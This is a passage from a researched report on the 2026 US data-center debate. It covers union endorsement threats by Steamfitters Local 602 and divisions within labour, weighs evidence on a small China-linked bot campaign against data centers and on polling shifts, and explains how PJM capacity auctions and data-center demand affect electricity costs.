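Unions whose members build data centers also have a financial stake in the debate, and they openly acknowledge it. By late August, Steamfitters UA Local 602 had warned candidates that they would lose its endorsement if they opposed new data centers. RedState then mentioned China and the unions in the same headline, which made the unions appear to be responding to China. Everything else known about the warning suggests that the union was talking about jobs.

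Steamfitters install the pipes that carry water, steam and refrigerant through large buildings, and data centers need a lot of pipe because their computers give off so much heat. Local 602's members work in Virginia, Maryland and Washington, DC, including the part of Northern Virginia known as Data Center Alley. The local belongs to the United Association (UA), the national union of plumbers and pipefitters.

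*Data Centers and the United Association*, Madello's guide for the UA's branches, uses Local 602 as a case study. Over four years the local gained more than 450 apprentices, an increase of about half, bringing the total above 1,360 in 2025. It also gained more than 1,600 members, an increase of about a third, bringing the total above 6,500. Madello writes that data centers "helped" bring this about, so some of the growth may have come from other work. He also writes that the growth led to better medical and pension benefits.

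### What the local told candidates

The fullest account of the warning is second-hand. Dmitri Bolt's article *Even Unions Are Recognizing That AI Data Centers Are America's Future* (2026), published on 28 August by the conservative site Townhall, summarised a report in The Wall Street Journal. Bolt wrote that Local 602 was warning candidates not to expect its endorsement if they opposed new data centers, because the local considered the construction boom vital to its members' future and its own.

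Bolt paraphrased the warning and did not say who issued it, when or where. The local does not appear to have published its own statement. "Opposing" data centers could mean wanting to ban them or just wanting their owners to pay more for electricity, so Bolt's summary does not make clear whether the union would still endorse a candidate who supported tighter rules but not a moratorium.

Local 602 was not the only union to warn candidates. Political Wire quoted the Journal as saying that unions and construction trade groups were "threatening to withhold support of candidates opposing the data-center projects". The Journal called this "the backlash to the backlash". According to *Data Centers and Building Trades*, a post on the labor organizer's blog Chief Organizer, the Journal quoted building trades unions in the Washington and Baltimore area and noted that workers had gone to planning meetings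 to argue for permits.

Losing Local 602's support would cost a candidate a modest amount of money. The local has a political account for supporting and opposing candidates, mainly in state and local elections. ProPublica's *Steamfitters Local 602 Section 527 Political Account* shows that the account spent between about $95,000 and $165,000 a year from 2018 to 2024, and that nearly all its income came from people who gave less than $200. Technology companies spend far more on politics, but the local's money could matter in a county council race. An endorsement may also bring volunteers and the votes of some of the local's 6,500 members.

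### Whether the unions were answering OpenAI

Bolt's article came out the day after X's announcement about the suspected bot farm, and RedState, a sister site of Townhall, linked the two subjects three days later. But even the introductory line of Smith's article describes the unions as responding to politicians rather than to China.

No account of Local 602's warning connects it with OpenAI's June report or X's announcement. Bolt attributed the unions' position to jobs, pay and training. Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*, another summary of the Journal's article, gives the same reasons and does not mention China. The stories were most likely grouped together because they were in the news the same week and both could be used against opponents of data centers.

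The unions had also been making the same case for months before OpenAI's report. In February a lawyer for the UA's locals in Maryland, Virginia and Washington, DC, wrote to Maryland legislators about a bill that would have required large electricity users to supply some generating capacity before connecting to the grid. The letter, Manno (2026), *House Bill 940 / Senate Bill 596*, argued that the bill would drive away projects that were among the most reliable sources of steady work and apprenticeships.

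The UA mentions China once in its guide, asking readers to imagine what would happen if America's data centers were built there instead, but it doesn't blame China for the opposition. The union blames "small groups of vocal residents" who it says do not represent the majority, which the polls make hard to believe.

### The case for the jobs

Hsu (2026), in *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, a report for NPR, profiled Jimmy Herrera, a worker near Washington who earns $43 an hour wiring a data center in Virginia. He is a fourth-year apprentice in Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). His employer had just raised his hours to 60 a week, with overtime at one and a half times or twice his normal rate. He has a seven-year-old daughter and is saving for a house. Close to half of his union's work is now at data centers. Its political coordinator, Don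 Slaiman, spent years on campaigns to save union jobs and sees the boom as a chance for blue-collar workers to get back into the middle class.

Opponents reply that most of these jobs disappear when the building opens, and they are right about the numbers. According to the UA's own guide, building a campus takes thousands of workers, but a medium-sized data center needs only 15 to 80 permanent employees.

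Unions respond that construction work is always temporary. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," said Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, in Plautz (2026), *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. A hospital also stops needing most of its pipefitters once it opens, and few people criticize hospitals for that. A construction worker's career consists of such jobs, and the union's role is to find the next one. Without new projects, members live on unemployment benefits until those run out, Todd Vachon of Rutgers University explained in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

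The UA adds that data centers still provide work after they open, because contractors maintain the cooling systems and owners replace much of the mechanical and electrical equipment every 10 to 15 years. The UA acknowledges in its guide that this work takes fewer people than the original construction. Northern Virginia offers some evidence that data center work can sustain a long career. Chris Brooks, who now works on the business side of Local 26, told NPR that he first worked on a data center site in 1999.

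This is a good answer to the claim that temporary jobs are worthless, but only if another project follows. In Northern Virginia, one has followed for more than 25 years. A rural county that will only ever have one data center gets a few years of work, and its residents still have the building after the pipefitters leave.

Unions also argue that a ban just moves the jobs. Slaiman wrote in The New York Times that if unions "reflexively say no", the work will go to states where unions are weaker. Madello, the UA's lead representative on data centers, told Maryland legislators in *Maryland Already Chose a Data-Driven Path on Data Centers* that projects they drive away will turn up "in Virginia or elsewhere". ProPublica's records list him as an officer of Local 602's political account in 2019. The argument is weaker for Local 602 than for Maryland, because the local's members work in Virginia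 too.

It's also unclear how much of the work goes to union members. According to the UA's guide, union contractors worked on 93 percent of the major projects that had reported a contractor. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites a survey by the Associated General Contractors that put the union share of data center construction at about a third. Both figures could be right, since a project can have a union contractor for the pipes and non-union crews for much of the rest, and the UA counted only large projects. Even a third is about three times the union share in construction as a whole, so the unions have good reason to prefer data centers to most other buildings.

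### Disagreement within labor

According to Jacobin, a socialist magazine, unions are split because data centers create construction jobs now, but the AI inside them may later eliminate jobs held mostly by other people. It is therefore reasonable for an electrician to want a data center built and for a nurse or call-center worker to oppose the AI it will run.

National Nurses United has endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a national moratorium. Sara Nelson, who leads the Association of Flight Attendants, wants construction to slow down until there are rules on AI at work, though her union had not formally endorsed the moratorium as of June. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, are more worried about driverless vehicles, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026).

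The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, has members on both sides of the disagreement and has tried to keep them all. At its convention in June, it passed a resolution that data centers should be built by union labor, that technology companies should pay their share of energy and water costs, and that workers need more protection from AI. The resolution did not call for a moratorium. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, said in April that people were presenting a "false choice" between workers and communities. The convention met the same week OpenAI published its report, but Bloomberg Law's account of the unions' disagreement is about jobs and surveillance at work and does not mention China.

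Chief Organizer thought that the AFL-CIO's position left each union to look after itself, and proposed that the building trades form a separate federation. It also thought the unions were making their threats too late, because politicians of both parties had already signed secret agreements with developers without any guarantee of union work. In its view, if the unions wanted to threaten someone, they should have done it before the politicians gave away anything the unions could bargain for.

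Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia University, also wanted earlier negotiations, but she told Plautz that local residents and other organisations of working people should take part alongside the building trades. She said a data center built with good union jobs can still raise questions about its effect on the community.

Stephen Lerner, who helped lead the Justice for Janitors campaign, raised a longer-term objection in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). About 80 percent of American construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War, and 11 percent do now. Lerner blamed part of the decline on unions concentrating on the best-paid large projects and leaving ordinary construction to non-union firms. He said this happened around Washington in the 1970s and 1980s, when union members were building the Metro system, and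 he expects it to happen again with data centers. On this view, Local 602's growth could leave it with many new members and little other work when the data center boom ends.

For Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026), Keith Brower Brown interviewed members of nine union locals building data centers and heard complaints about working conditions, higher utility bills and unions becoming "community pariahs". An electrician in California described 58-hour weeks in which people worked crowded together and yelled about ladders. An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, said her site had almost no fully qualified electricians to train her, which is a serious problem for the unions' argument about apprenticeships. Both used false names because union officers did not want members to criticise the projects publicly. Nine locals are not a representative sample, and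 the article does not say that Local 602 was one of them, but the interviews show that a union's endorsement policy does not necessarily reflect the views of all its members.

### Ties between unions and AI companies

Technology companies have been helping pay for union training. In March the building trades' national federation, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), announced partnerships with OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm BlackRock. Labor Notes described these as deals to fund apprenticeships and hire more union workers. In April NABTU signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for a Stargate campus in Michigan, where about 700 union members were working by the summer. Microsoft expanded its own training partnership with NABTU, and the United Association announced that Google was backing its training fund.

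The relationship became openly political on 28 September. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that OpenAI, SoftBank, the private equity firm Blackstone and its data center company QTS had formed the American Infrastructure Alliance with several unions, including the IBEW and the UA. The group wants to avoid moratoriums by agreeing on standards with state and local officials in 2027. It planned to begin in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina, all outside Local 602's territory.

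Local 602's parent union is now a partner of OpenAI, whose report on Chinese posts started much of the summer's argument. There is no evidence that OpenAI was behind the local's warning, and a union whose membership has grown by a third has its own reasons to want more data centers. But the training money gives union leaders one more reason to overlook complaints like those Labor Notes heard.

The companies get political help in return. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that the way the unions engage the community is part of what they offer, and that "it's helpful to have us in the room." The UA's guide says developers sometimes tell local unions where their support would be most useful, and it supplies talking points for public hearings. It also describes a zoning hearing where advance work with local unions filled the room with supporters.

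Power the Future had made a similar accusation against environmental groups, saying that national organisations wrote the talking points for local fights. People on both sides who use prepared arguments still have a real stake in the outcome, since the pipefitters who use the UA's arguments want the work and the residents who use Food & Water Watch's live next door.

### Candidates and the November elections

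The clearest case of a candidate gaining union support over the issue is in Kansas. Bolt reported that a union of heating, air conditioning and railroad workers had endorsed Ty Masterson, the Republican candidate for governor, mainly because his Democratic opponent opposed data center development. Bolt called this a break with the union's long-standing political habits.

Other cases are less clear. In Maine, construction unions that backed the Democrat Graham Platner for the Senate grew worried when he said he was open to "anything" that would slow data centers, according to Banker & Tradesman's *In Maine and Mass Dems Economic Tightrope on Display*. Their worry does not show that they withdrew their support. Nobody appears to have identified a candidate in Virginia, Maryland or Washington, DC, who lost Local 602's endorsement over data centers.

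Unions had more visible success with legislators earlier in the year. Plautz reported that they helped defeat bills to regulate data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania. In Colorado, Democratic legislator Cathy Kipp added tax incentives to her bill to win unions over, then withdrew the bill when they still objected. Maine's unions supported a bill to study possible restrictions until legislators added a temporary ban. The governor then vetoed the bill.

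Some politicians avoided the choice. Union leaders helped write the standards that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, proposed in May. The standards would require developers to pay prevailing wages, submit training plans and create at least 200 construction jobs. That suggests the building trades can accept limits on data centers if they come with guarantees for union members.

Despite the threats, scores of candidates for Congress and governor won in November after promising tougher limits or bans on data centers, and voters passed 45 of 46 ballot measures restricting the projects, according to Labor Notes. Some of those winners may have had union support, so the results can't show how much an endorsement helped. But they are consistent with Chief Organizer's prediction that the threat would be "minor to nonexistent" in most places.

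The split continued after the election. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the building trades strongly supported a bill in Congress that would help data centers by speeding up permits, while unions of dockworkers, flight attendants and nurses opposed it. Two days later, Labor Notes reported that a few senior building trades officers had begun to compromise.

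## Whether the campaign reached anyone or changed opinion

The unions could argue for data centers whether or not anyone had seen the Chinese posts, but blaming China for the opposition makes sense only if people read them. OpenAI said in June that the posts had almost no audience, but it published no figures. More evidence came at the end of August, after X announced something that at first seemed much larger.

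### What X disclosed

On 27 August, X's government affairs account announced that the company's safety team had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts involved in influence operations", according to the Washington Free Beacon. The team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy in a way that X thought "could manipulate a legitimate debate". These 200 accounts blamed data centers for high household electricity prices and strain on the grid, and some shared cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense.

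One in a thousand of the accounts, or 200 out of 200,000, posted about data centers. DiResta noticed that politicians were already claiming that 200,000 Chinese accounts were manufacturing opposition. X made this mistake easy by leading with the large number and not saying what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. No one outside the company knows whether they were attacking Taiwan, selling cryptocurrency, sitting idle or doing something else.

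X did not name any accounts or operators. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X also gave no details of the ties to China and no figures for reach or engagement, although TechRadar's headline said the accounts were posting "to thousands of followers". DiResta asked whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or just one theme in a much larger spam operation. A dedicated campaign would suggest that somebody in China cared about American data centers in particular, while a spam operation might have picked the subject because it was in the news.

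X did not say clearly what it had done with the accounts. Deseret News' *Chinese social media bots push anti data center talking points* (2026) quoted X's statement that it suspends accounts that violate its authenticity policy, which describes a general practice. Axios said it was unclear what action X would take, and X did not reply to its request for comment.

### Clemson's search for the posts

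Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, found a way to check some of this without X's help. He took an obscure hashtag, capacityauction, from a screenshot in X's announcement and searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from accounts X has suspended.

The search returned 90 posts, all from January, according to TNW's summary of what Linvill told Business Insider. He identified at least 59 accounts whose posts nobody had liked, shared or answered. According to his spreadsheet, each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill thought X had probably removed the accounts before they could gather a following, and he called the episode a "non-story".

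He also concluded that this was the operation OpenAI had reported in June, saying the two were "very, very clearly connected." X's samples included images from OpenAI's report, the hashtag was one OpenAI had listed, and many of the posts Linvill found were links of the kind OpenAI had described. January also falls within the period Nimmo gave reporters.

Several of the links led to local coverage of an auction held by PJM, so PJM was almost certainly the grid operator that OpenAI did not name. The links also make it likely that X's August announcement described the same campaign against data centers. X may have found the accounts independently or started from the screenshots OpenAI published in June. Either way, people who cited OpenAI and X as two separate discoveries were probably counting one operation twice. X's announcement had 3.2 million views by the time TNW wrote about it, far more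 than the posts it described.

### What one hashtag can miss

Linvill's search was incomplete, judging by his own numbers. If 59 accounts each posted at least twice, they produced at least 118 posts, but he found only 90. At least 28 must have lacked the hashtag. The 59 accounts are also fewer than a third of the 200 that X counted. Some of the others may have used #datacenters or #datacentersuccess, which OpenAI also listed, or no hashtag at all. The search covered only X data, but the operators had also planned to work on Facebook.

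A more serious problem is that Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts. An account that X had overlooked would not have been there, even if it had attracted thousands of followers, so the search was more likely to find failures than successes. But Linvill started from an example that X had chosen, and a company announcing a threat would presumably show some of its more impressive evidence. That example led to accounts with no engagement.

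"No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. His data don't quite support that, because people can see a post without liking or answering it. A few Americans probably saw one of the cartoons, but new accounts that last for two or three posts have little chance of reaching many people. TNW had not reviewed the spreadsheet, so the details come from Linvill's description of it.

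The search also can't show whether the cartoons would have spread if X had left them up. Linvill attributed their failure to the suspensions, not to the quality of the message. This is a good argument for removing such accounts quickly, and X deserves some credit if it did so in January. It also means a similar operation might do better on a platform that is slower to act.

### Other searches for foreign influence

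Linvill had been looking for Chinese activity on the subject before X's announcement and had found little. He told NPR in June that China usually cares more about what Americans think of China than about "what's happening in your own backyard". He thought Chinese state media were much more intent on promoting Chinese data centers than on criticizing American ones. The Bitcoin Policy Institute had given the opposite impression by quoting a few critical items, which can't show what state media mostly publish.

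Linvill discussed the usual targets of Chinese influence operations in a Straits Times article, republished by News Times as *China-linked influence operations tap US divisions on AI*. He said most either try to silence critics among Chinese people living in the West or target China's neighbors, lately Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines. This fits the accounts OpenAI banned, whose users also harassed Chinese dissidents abroad.

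Linvill nevertheless expected more operations, because Chinese operators were experimenting with AI tools and China had faced almost no consequences for earlier campaigns. The United States had indicted a few people in China, but he called the indictments meaningless because nobody would ever arrest them.

By June 2026, the social media analysis company Graphika had spent a year tracking opposition to data centers on several platforms, including Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok. Its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED that domestic actors were leading the conversation. She had seen no organized or large-scale campaign traceable to a foreign actor, apart from a network with AI-generated avatars that commented on many social issues, and some Facebook pages that may exist just to make money.

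One such page, "Indiana Life", has tens of thousands of followers and seems to have reached far more people than the Chinese contractor did. If foreigners influenced Americans' views of data centers this year, those seeking advertising revenue may have had more effect than those working for Beijing.

Graphika does not seem to have noticed the operation OpenAI reported, unless the accounts with the avatars were part of it. Graphika could easily have missed a few dozen accounts that posted two or three times in January. Its finding is therefore good evidence against a large, visible campaign but weak evidence against small ones.

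Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026), a later summary, described a somewhat larger Chinese effort. It reported that Graphika had linked 119 fake accounts on 10 platforms to Spamouflage, the network that had attacked Lynas Rare Earths. The accounts reportedly posted AI-generated material about AI, data centers and competition between the United States and China. This could be the network with the avatars that Sadek had mentioned. However, a radio station's short summary is weak evidence for the claim, and it gives no audience figures for the accounts.

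### Effort and effect

Even if all 200,000 accounts in the bot farm on X had posted about data centers, that would not show that anyone paid attention. DiResta's rule at Stanford was that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". The six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms had produced nearly 8,000 times as many posts as Linvill's search found, and most of the networks' posts got no likes. The likes on the rest may have come from other fake accounts. DiResta and her colleagues found that real Americans overwhelmingly dominated the conversations the networks had tried to enter.

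A low average can also hide a success. One of the 2022 networks failed hundreds of thousands of times and still had a hit. For X's 200 accounts, it would be most useful to know how many views their most successful post got and roughly who viewed it. X could look this up but has not published it.

### What the polls measured

Opposition to data centers grew during the campaign, and polls are the best evidence of when. They don't separate people who saw the posts from people who didn't, so they can't measure the campaign's effect directly. But they can show whether the timing of the shift and people's reasons for it are consistent with the campaign having had an effect.

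The most quoted figure is Gallup's finding that 71 percent of Americans oppose an AI data center in their area. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported it on 13 May, but the interviews took place from 2 to 18 March. Gallup questioned 1,000 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 4 points (The Washington Times, 2026). It asked about "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI, and offered four answers from strongly favor to strongly oppose, with no middle option.

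The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a similar question in February and March and found that 49 percent opposed local data centers. When it asked again between 16 June and 19 July, 61 percent did. The second survey questioned 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online, and had a margin of error of 3.5 points (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). The 12-point rise was the largest change on any AI question in the center's surveys.

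Gallup and Annenberg polled people about new data centers at about the same time in March, but their figures for opposition differed by 22 points. Most of the gap probably comes from the answer choices, since Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed new data centers. In Annenberg's spring survey, 49 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favor, so 70 percent of those who took a side were opposed. The same calculation for Gallup gives 72 percent. By the summer, opposition among Annenberg respondents who took a side had reached 81 percent.

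Combining the Gallup and Annenberg figures gives a false trend. Gallup published a figure of 71 percent opposition in May and Annenberg published 61 percent in August, which looks like a 10-point fall over a period when Annenberg's own figure rose 12 points.

Other pollsters asked different questions. Change Research (2026) asked voters about building data centers across the country. Public First asked about a data center within three miles of home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). Heatmap, a climate news outlet, asked about a moratorium in a poll that WIRED cited in June. In a poll that Axios cited in August, YouGov asked whether new data centers are good for the country.

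| Pollster | When | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025, December 2025, April 2026 | Building data centers across the United States | 14%, then 42%, then 53% opposed |
| Public First | January and July 2026 | A data center within three miles of home | 28%, then 41% opposed |
| Gallup | 2–18 March 2026 | An AI data center in your area | 71% opposed |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March and 16 June–19 July 2026 | New data centers in your area, with a neutral answer | 49%, then 61% opposed |
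| Heatmap | Published in early June 2026 | A moratorium on data center development | More than half in favor |
| YouGov | Published on 25 August 2026 | Whether new data centers are good or bad for the country | 24% good, 47% bad |

Axios wrote that Annenberg's result "squares with" YouGov's. The two results point in the same direction, but someone can think data centers are good for the country and still not want one nearby, so only a change within one row of the table is evidence of a trend.

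### Whether the timing fits

The known posts went out in January, and X suspended the accounts Linvill found after a few posts each. The 12-point increase Annenberg measured, which represents about 30 million adults, came after its spring survey ended in March. The cartoons appeared in a set of 90 posts that got no engagement, so they can't have persuaded that many people months after disappearing from X.

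Gallup conducted its interviews after January, so timing alone does not rule out the posts having influenced its figure. In Change Research's surveys, which began much earlier, opposition to building data centers nationally rose by 28 points between March and December 2025, and by another 11 points by April 2026. Most of the change came before the posts Linvill found. Nimmo said the campaign had begun in late 2025, so a few posts may have come before the December survey, but they could not have caused a shift that had been under way since spring.

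Opposition in these surveys grew by about three points a month before December and slightly more slowly afterwards. Three surveys are too few to say much about the pace, but they show no sign of a jump in January. Change Research noted that opinion turned as big projects by companies such as Meta, Google and Amazon became visible in communities around the country, and as local hearings brought the subject into the news.

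The increase Public First found is harder to interpret, because its first survey was in January, when the posts were still going out. Opposition rose by 20 points among Kamala Harris voters and by 8 among Trump voters. Seb Wride, Public First's head of polling, said it was rare to see political attitudes change so fast. But opinion had also been moving quickly in 2025, so the speed of the change does not necessarily point to manipulation. TNW reported that protests had reached 42 states by July and that moratoriums had passed 500 by August, so Americans had plenty of other reasons to be thinking about data centers.

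People's reasons for opposing data centers don't match the posts very well either. The posts OpenAI described were mainly about electricity prices. In a separate web survey in April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers consume, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent energy. Only about one in five gave economic reasons, which included higher utility bills and other costs. If the posts had been driving opinion, bills should have come up more often. Gallup also found that 63 percent of people in the West opposed a local data center, although PJM, whose auctions the posts were about, doesn't operate there.

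Annenberg found that Americans' views of AI in general barely changed between spring and summer. The share who expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next 10 years went from 42 percent to 39 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that a foreign campaign was turning Americans against AI as a whole, but a campaign aimed only at data centers could have turned people against them without changing views of AI in general.

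Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30, at 70 percent, compared with 57 percent among those aged 65 and older, but Gallup found no meaningful difference by age. The gap in Annenberg's results could reflect the greater time younger people spend online, where fake accounts might reach them, but where they would also see more posts by real Americans.

### What remains possible

The posts OpenAI and Linvill found almost certainly did not change national opinion. An undetected operation is harder to rule out, but it would have to be very large to explain the change in the polls. Researchers look for unusual sharing, so they would probably notice fake accounts that reached tens of millions of people.

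Chinese operators do sometimes reach a real audience. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published on 30 October, describes three sets of accounts on X connected with Spamouflage or other pro-China activity before the midterm elections. One account, with 13,700 followers, regularly drew responses from real people. In another case, the operators appear to have taken over or bought a Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers. An established account already has readers, so using one avoids the problem the January accounts had. Still, most of the engagement with the three sets came from other accounts in the same networks, and Graphika's main findings concern elections and divisive politics rather than data centers.

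A small campaign might also matter locally without showing up in a national poll. A county board may have five members, and a few dozen angry residents can fill its meeting room. The January posts linked to local news, so their operators may have been targeting particular places, but nobody has identified a local decision that the posts affected. Greg Abbott, the most prominent politician to turn against the pace of construction, said his constituents had persuaded him.

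The most serious remaining possibility is that China paid American influencers to oppose data centers, because influencers have real followers and don't need fake names. None of the searches for inauthentic accounts would catch them. Linvill told NPR that he could not rule out such payments, though he saw no need for them when so many real people already cared about the subject. The tactic has been used in this debate, with influencers paid to warn about China. Evidence of Chinese payments would be in contracts and bank records, which prosecutors, unlike social media researchers, can demand.

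## Whether data centers were raising electricity bills

The covert posts claimed that data centers were driving up capacity prices and household bills. TechSpot called the claim true, and it is mostly right for the region the posts were about. But a figure that several outlets repeated does not measure household bills, and nationwide studies have found little or no link between data centers and what households pay.

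### How PJM's auction sets a price

Some of the news stories the posts linked to covered PJM's capacity auction for June 2027 to May 2028, according to TNW. PJM buys capacity separately from the electricity itself, and it held this auction in December 2025.

PJM starts with a forecast of the highest demand in the delivery year. According to a PJM presentation by Langbein (2025), the forecast for 2027/28 was 164,579 megawatts, 5,250 more than for the year before. The energy supplier Calpine Solutions, in *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025), attributed 5,100 of those extra megawatts to data centers.

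PJM aims for generating capacity 20 percent above forecast peak demand, in case plants fail. It counts only part of each plant's full output, based on how reliably the plant is likely to run when the grid is most strained, and the average is about 77 percent. PJM's target was therefore about 93 percent of the forecast peak (1.20 × 0.772 = 0.926), or about 152,400 of these discounted megawatts.

Power plant owners then offer their capacity at a price, as do companies that promise to cut their customers' use at peak times. PJM picks the cheapest combination of offers that meets the target, and everyone it accepts gets the same price, even an owner who would have taken much less. Normally that price is roughly the highest offer PJM has to accept. When there isn't enough capacity to meet the target, the price rises until it hits the cap. Because the same price applies to all the capacity PJM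 buys, even a small increase is expensive. An extra $10 a day for each of the roughly 134,000 megawatts it bought in December would add about $490 million to a year's cost.

The December auction cleared at the cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day, the price of keeping one megawatt available for one day. PJM still fell 6,623 megawatts short of its target, according to its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). The cap exists because Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to federal regulators that the maximum price was unreasonable, and PJM agreed to a lower one. PJM estimated that the price would have been $529.80 in most of the region without the cap.

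The next auction, in July 2026, also cleared at the cap, which had fallen slightly to $325. PJM (2026) announced a shortfall of 6,831 megawatts, slightly larger than in the previous auction. In PJM's simulation, the auction would have cost $13.3 billion more without the cap, although sellers might then have made different offers.

PJM charges utilities and other retail suppliers roughly according to how much electricity their customers use when demand on the grid is highest. The suppliers recover the money through their rates.

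### What 3 kilowatts costs

A household that adds 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) to the grid's highest demand, perhaps by running the air conditioner and the oven on the hottest afternoon of the year, would need capacity costing about $365 a year at $333.44 per megawatt per day (0.003 × 333.44 × 365). At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, it would cost about $32 a year, or about $28 a month less. The prices and totals in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), and the last column repeats this calculation for each year.

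| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought times price | Yearly cost of 3 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $356 |

The example is much simpler than a real bill. It ignores PJM's reserve requirement and its discounting of plants, which together would lower the $365 to about $338. It also assumes that the household's supplier pays the auction price. Many utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, and PJM notes that the auction price does not apply to the demand these cover. A customer on a fixed-rate contract may see no change until the contract ends. PJM also changed how it rates plants in 2025/26, so a megawatt of capacity that year is not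 quite comparable to one from the year before.

The auction in the news stories could not have raised anyone's bill by January 2026, when the posts went out, because customers don't start paying its $333.44 price until June 2027. But PJM's customers were already paying the price set in the 2025/26 auction, which was more than nine times the previous year's.

### What the market monitor attributes to data centers

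Monitoring Analytics is the independent company that checks PJM's markets for problems such as sellers with too much power over prices. Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) calls the growth of data centers "the primary reason" for the tight supply and high capacity prices. To measure this effect, the company estimated what each auction would have cost if the demand forecast had left out all data centers, existing or expected.

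By this method, data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of capacity for 2025/26, $7.3 billion for 2026/27 and $6.5 billion for 2027/28. They accounted for 49 percent of the cost of those three auctions, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026). The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers added another $6.3 billion in the July auction. That brings the amount they added to $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of the cost of all four auctions.

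The yearly amount has gone down while data centers have kept growing, probably because more data centers can't raise the price once it reaches the cap. Data centers also don't account for the entire increase in capacity costs since 2024/25. Subtracting the monitor's figures from the totals leaves about $5.4 billion for 2025/26 and about $10 billion for 2028/29, compared with $2.2 billion for the whole 2024/25 auction. Some of the first jump is due to Dominion's territory in Virginia, which joined the auction in 2025/26. The monitor acknowledged, in a passage that RTO Insider quoted, that supply might have become tight without data centers, though slowly enough to give the market more time to respond.

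The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reported the monitor's finding that forecasts of unbuilt data centers had raised the December price by 61 percent, while existing and committed ones had raised it by only 4 percent. If developers cancel the forecast projects, other customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

The monitor is a better source on this than OpenAI or the environmental groups because it has no stake in whether data centers are built. It does firmly believe that data centers should bring their own power plants, and it describes the present arrangement as a "massive wealth transfer". It also saw problems beyond data centers, concluding that the results of the three auctions up to December 2025 were not competitive.

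Capacity was also a fairly small part of PJM's wholesale electricity cost in 2025, at 15.8 percent, compared with almost 60 percent for electricity itself. The total wholesale cost rose by $27.15 per megawatt-hour that year, or 49 percent. Capacity contributed $9.48 of the increase, and fuel and similar costs contributed about the same amount. Judging by the available descriptions, the posts left fuel out. However, the high capacity price applied for only seven months of 2025, so its effect over a full year is larger than these figures suggest.

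### The 267 percent figure

In June, TechSpot and Engadget supported the posts' claim with a Bloomberg figure. Engadget wrote that electricity "now costs as much as 267 percent more for a month" than five years ago in areas near data centers. Readers would naturally take this to mean their monthly bills.

Bloomberg's *AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring* (2025) describes wholesale electricity prices, and its summary says that customers are bearing the cost. Bloomberg reviewed prices at tens of thousands of locations across the country, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). These locations are nodes, the points on the grid where operators set local prices. The 267 percent increase occurred at some nodes near data centers between April 2020 and April 2025.

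On 5 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren made the same mistake as Engadget when she said that bills near data centers had gone up by as much as 267 percent. *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated her statement "Mostly False" and noted that CBS News and Fortune had also misread Bloomberg. Kenneth Gillingham, a Yale economist, told McCullough that electricity supply makes up only 30 to 50 percent of a household bill, with most of the rest going to wires and taxes. Even if a supplier had bought all its power at the worst of Bloomberg's nodes and passed on the full cost, the bill would have gone up by roughly 80 to 130 percent.

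Starting in April 2020 also exaggerates the increase, because that was the first full month of pandemic lockdowns, when demand was low and natural gas was unusually cheap. Prices at a single node may also not represent those across its region. The National Center for Energy Analytics describes a University of Southern California study that found a different pattern across 55 large pricing zones than at individual nodes.

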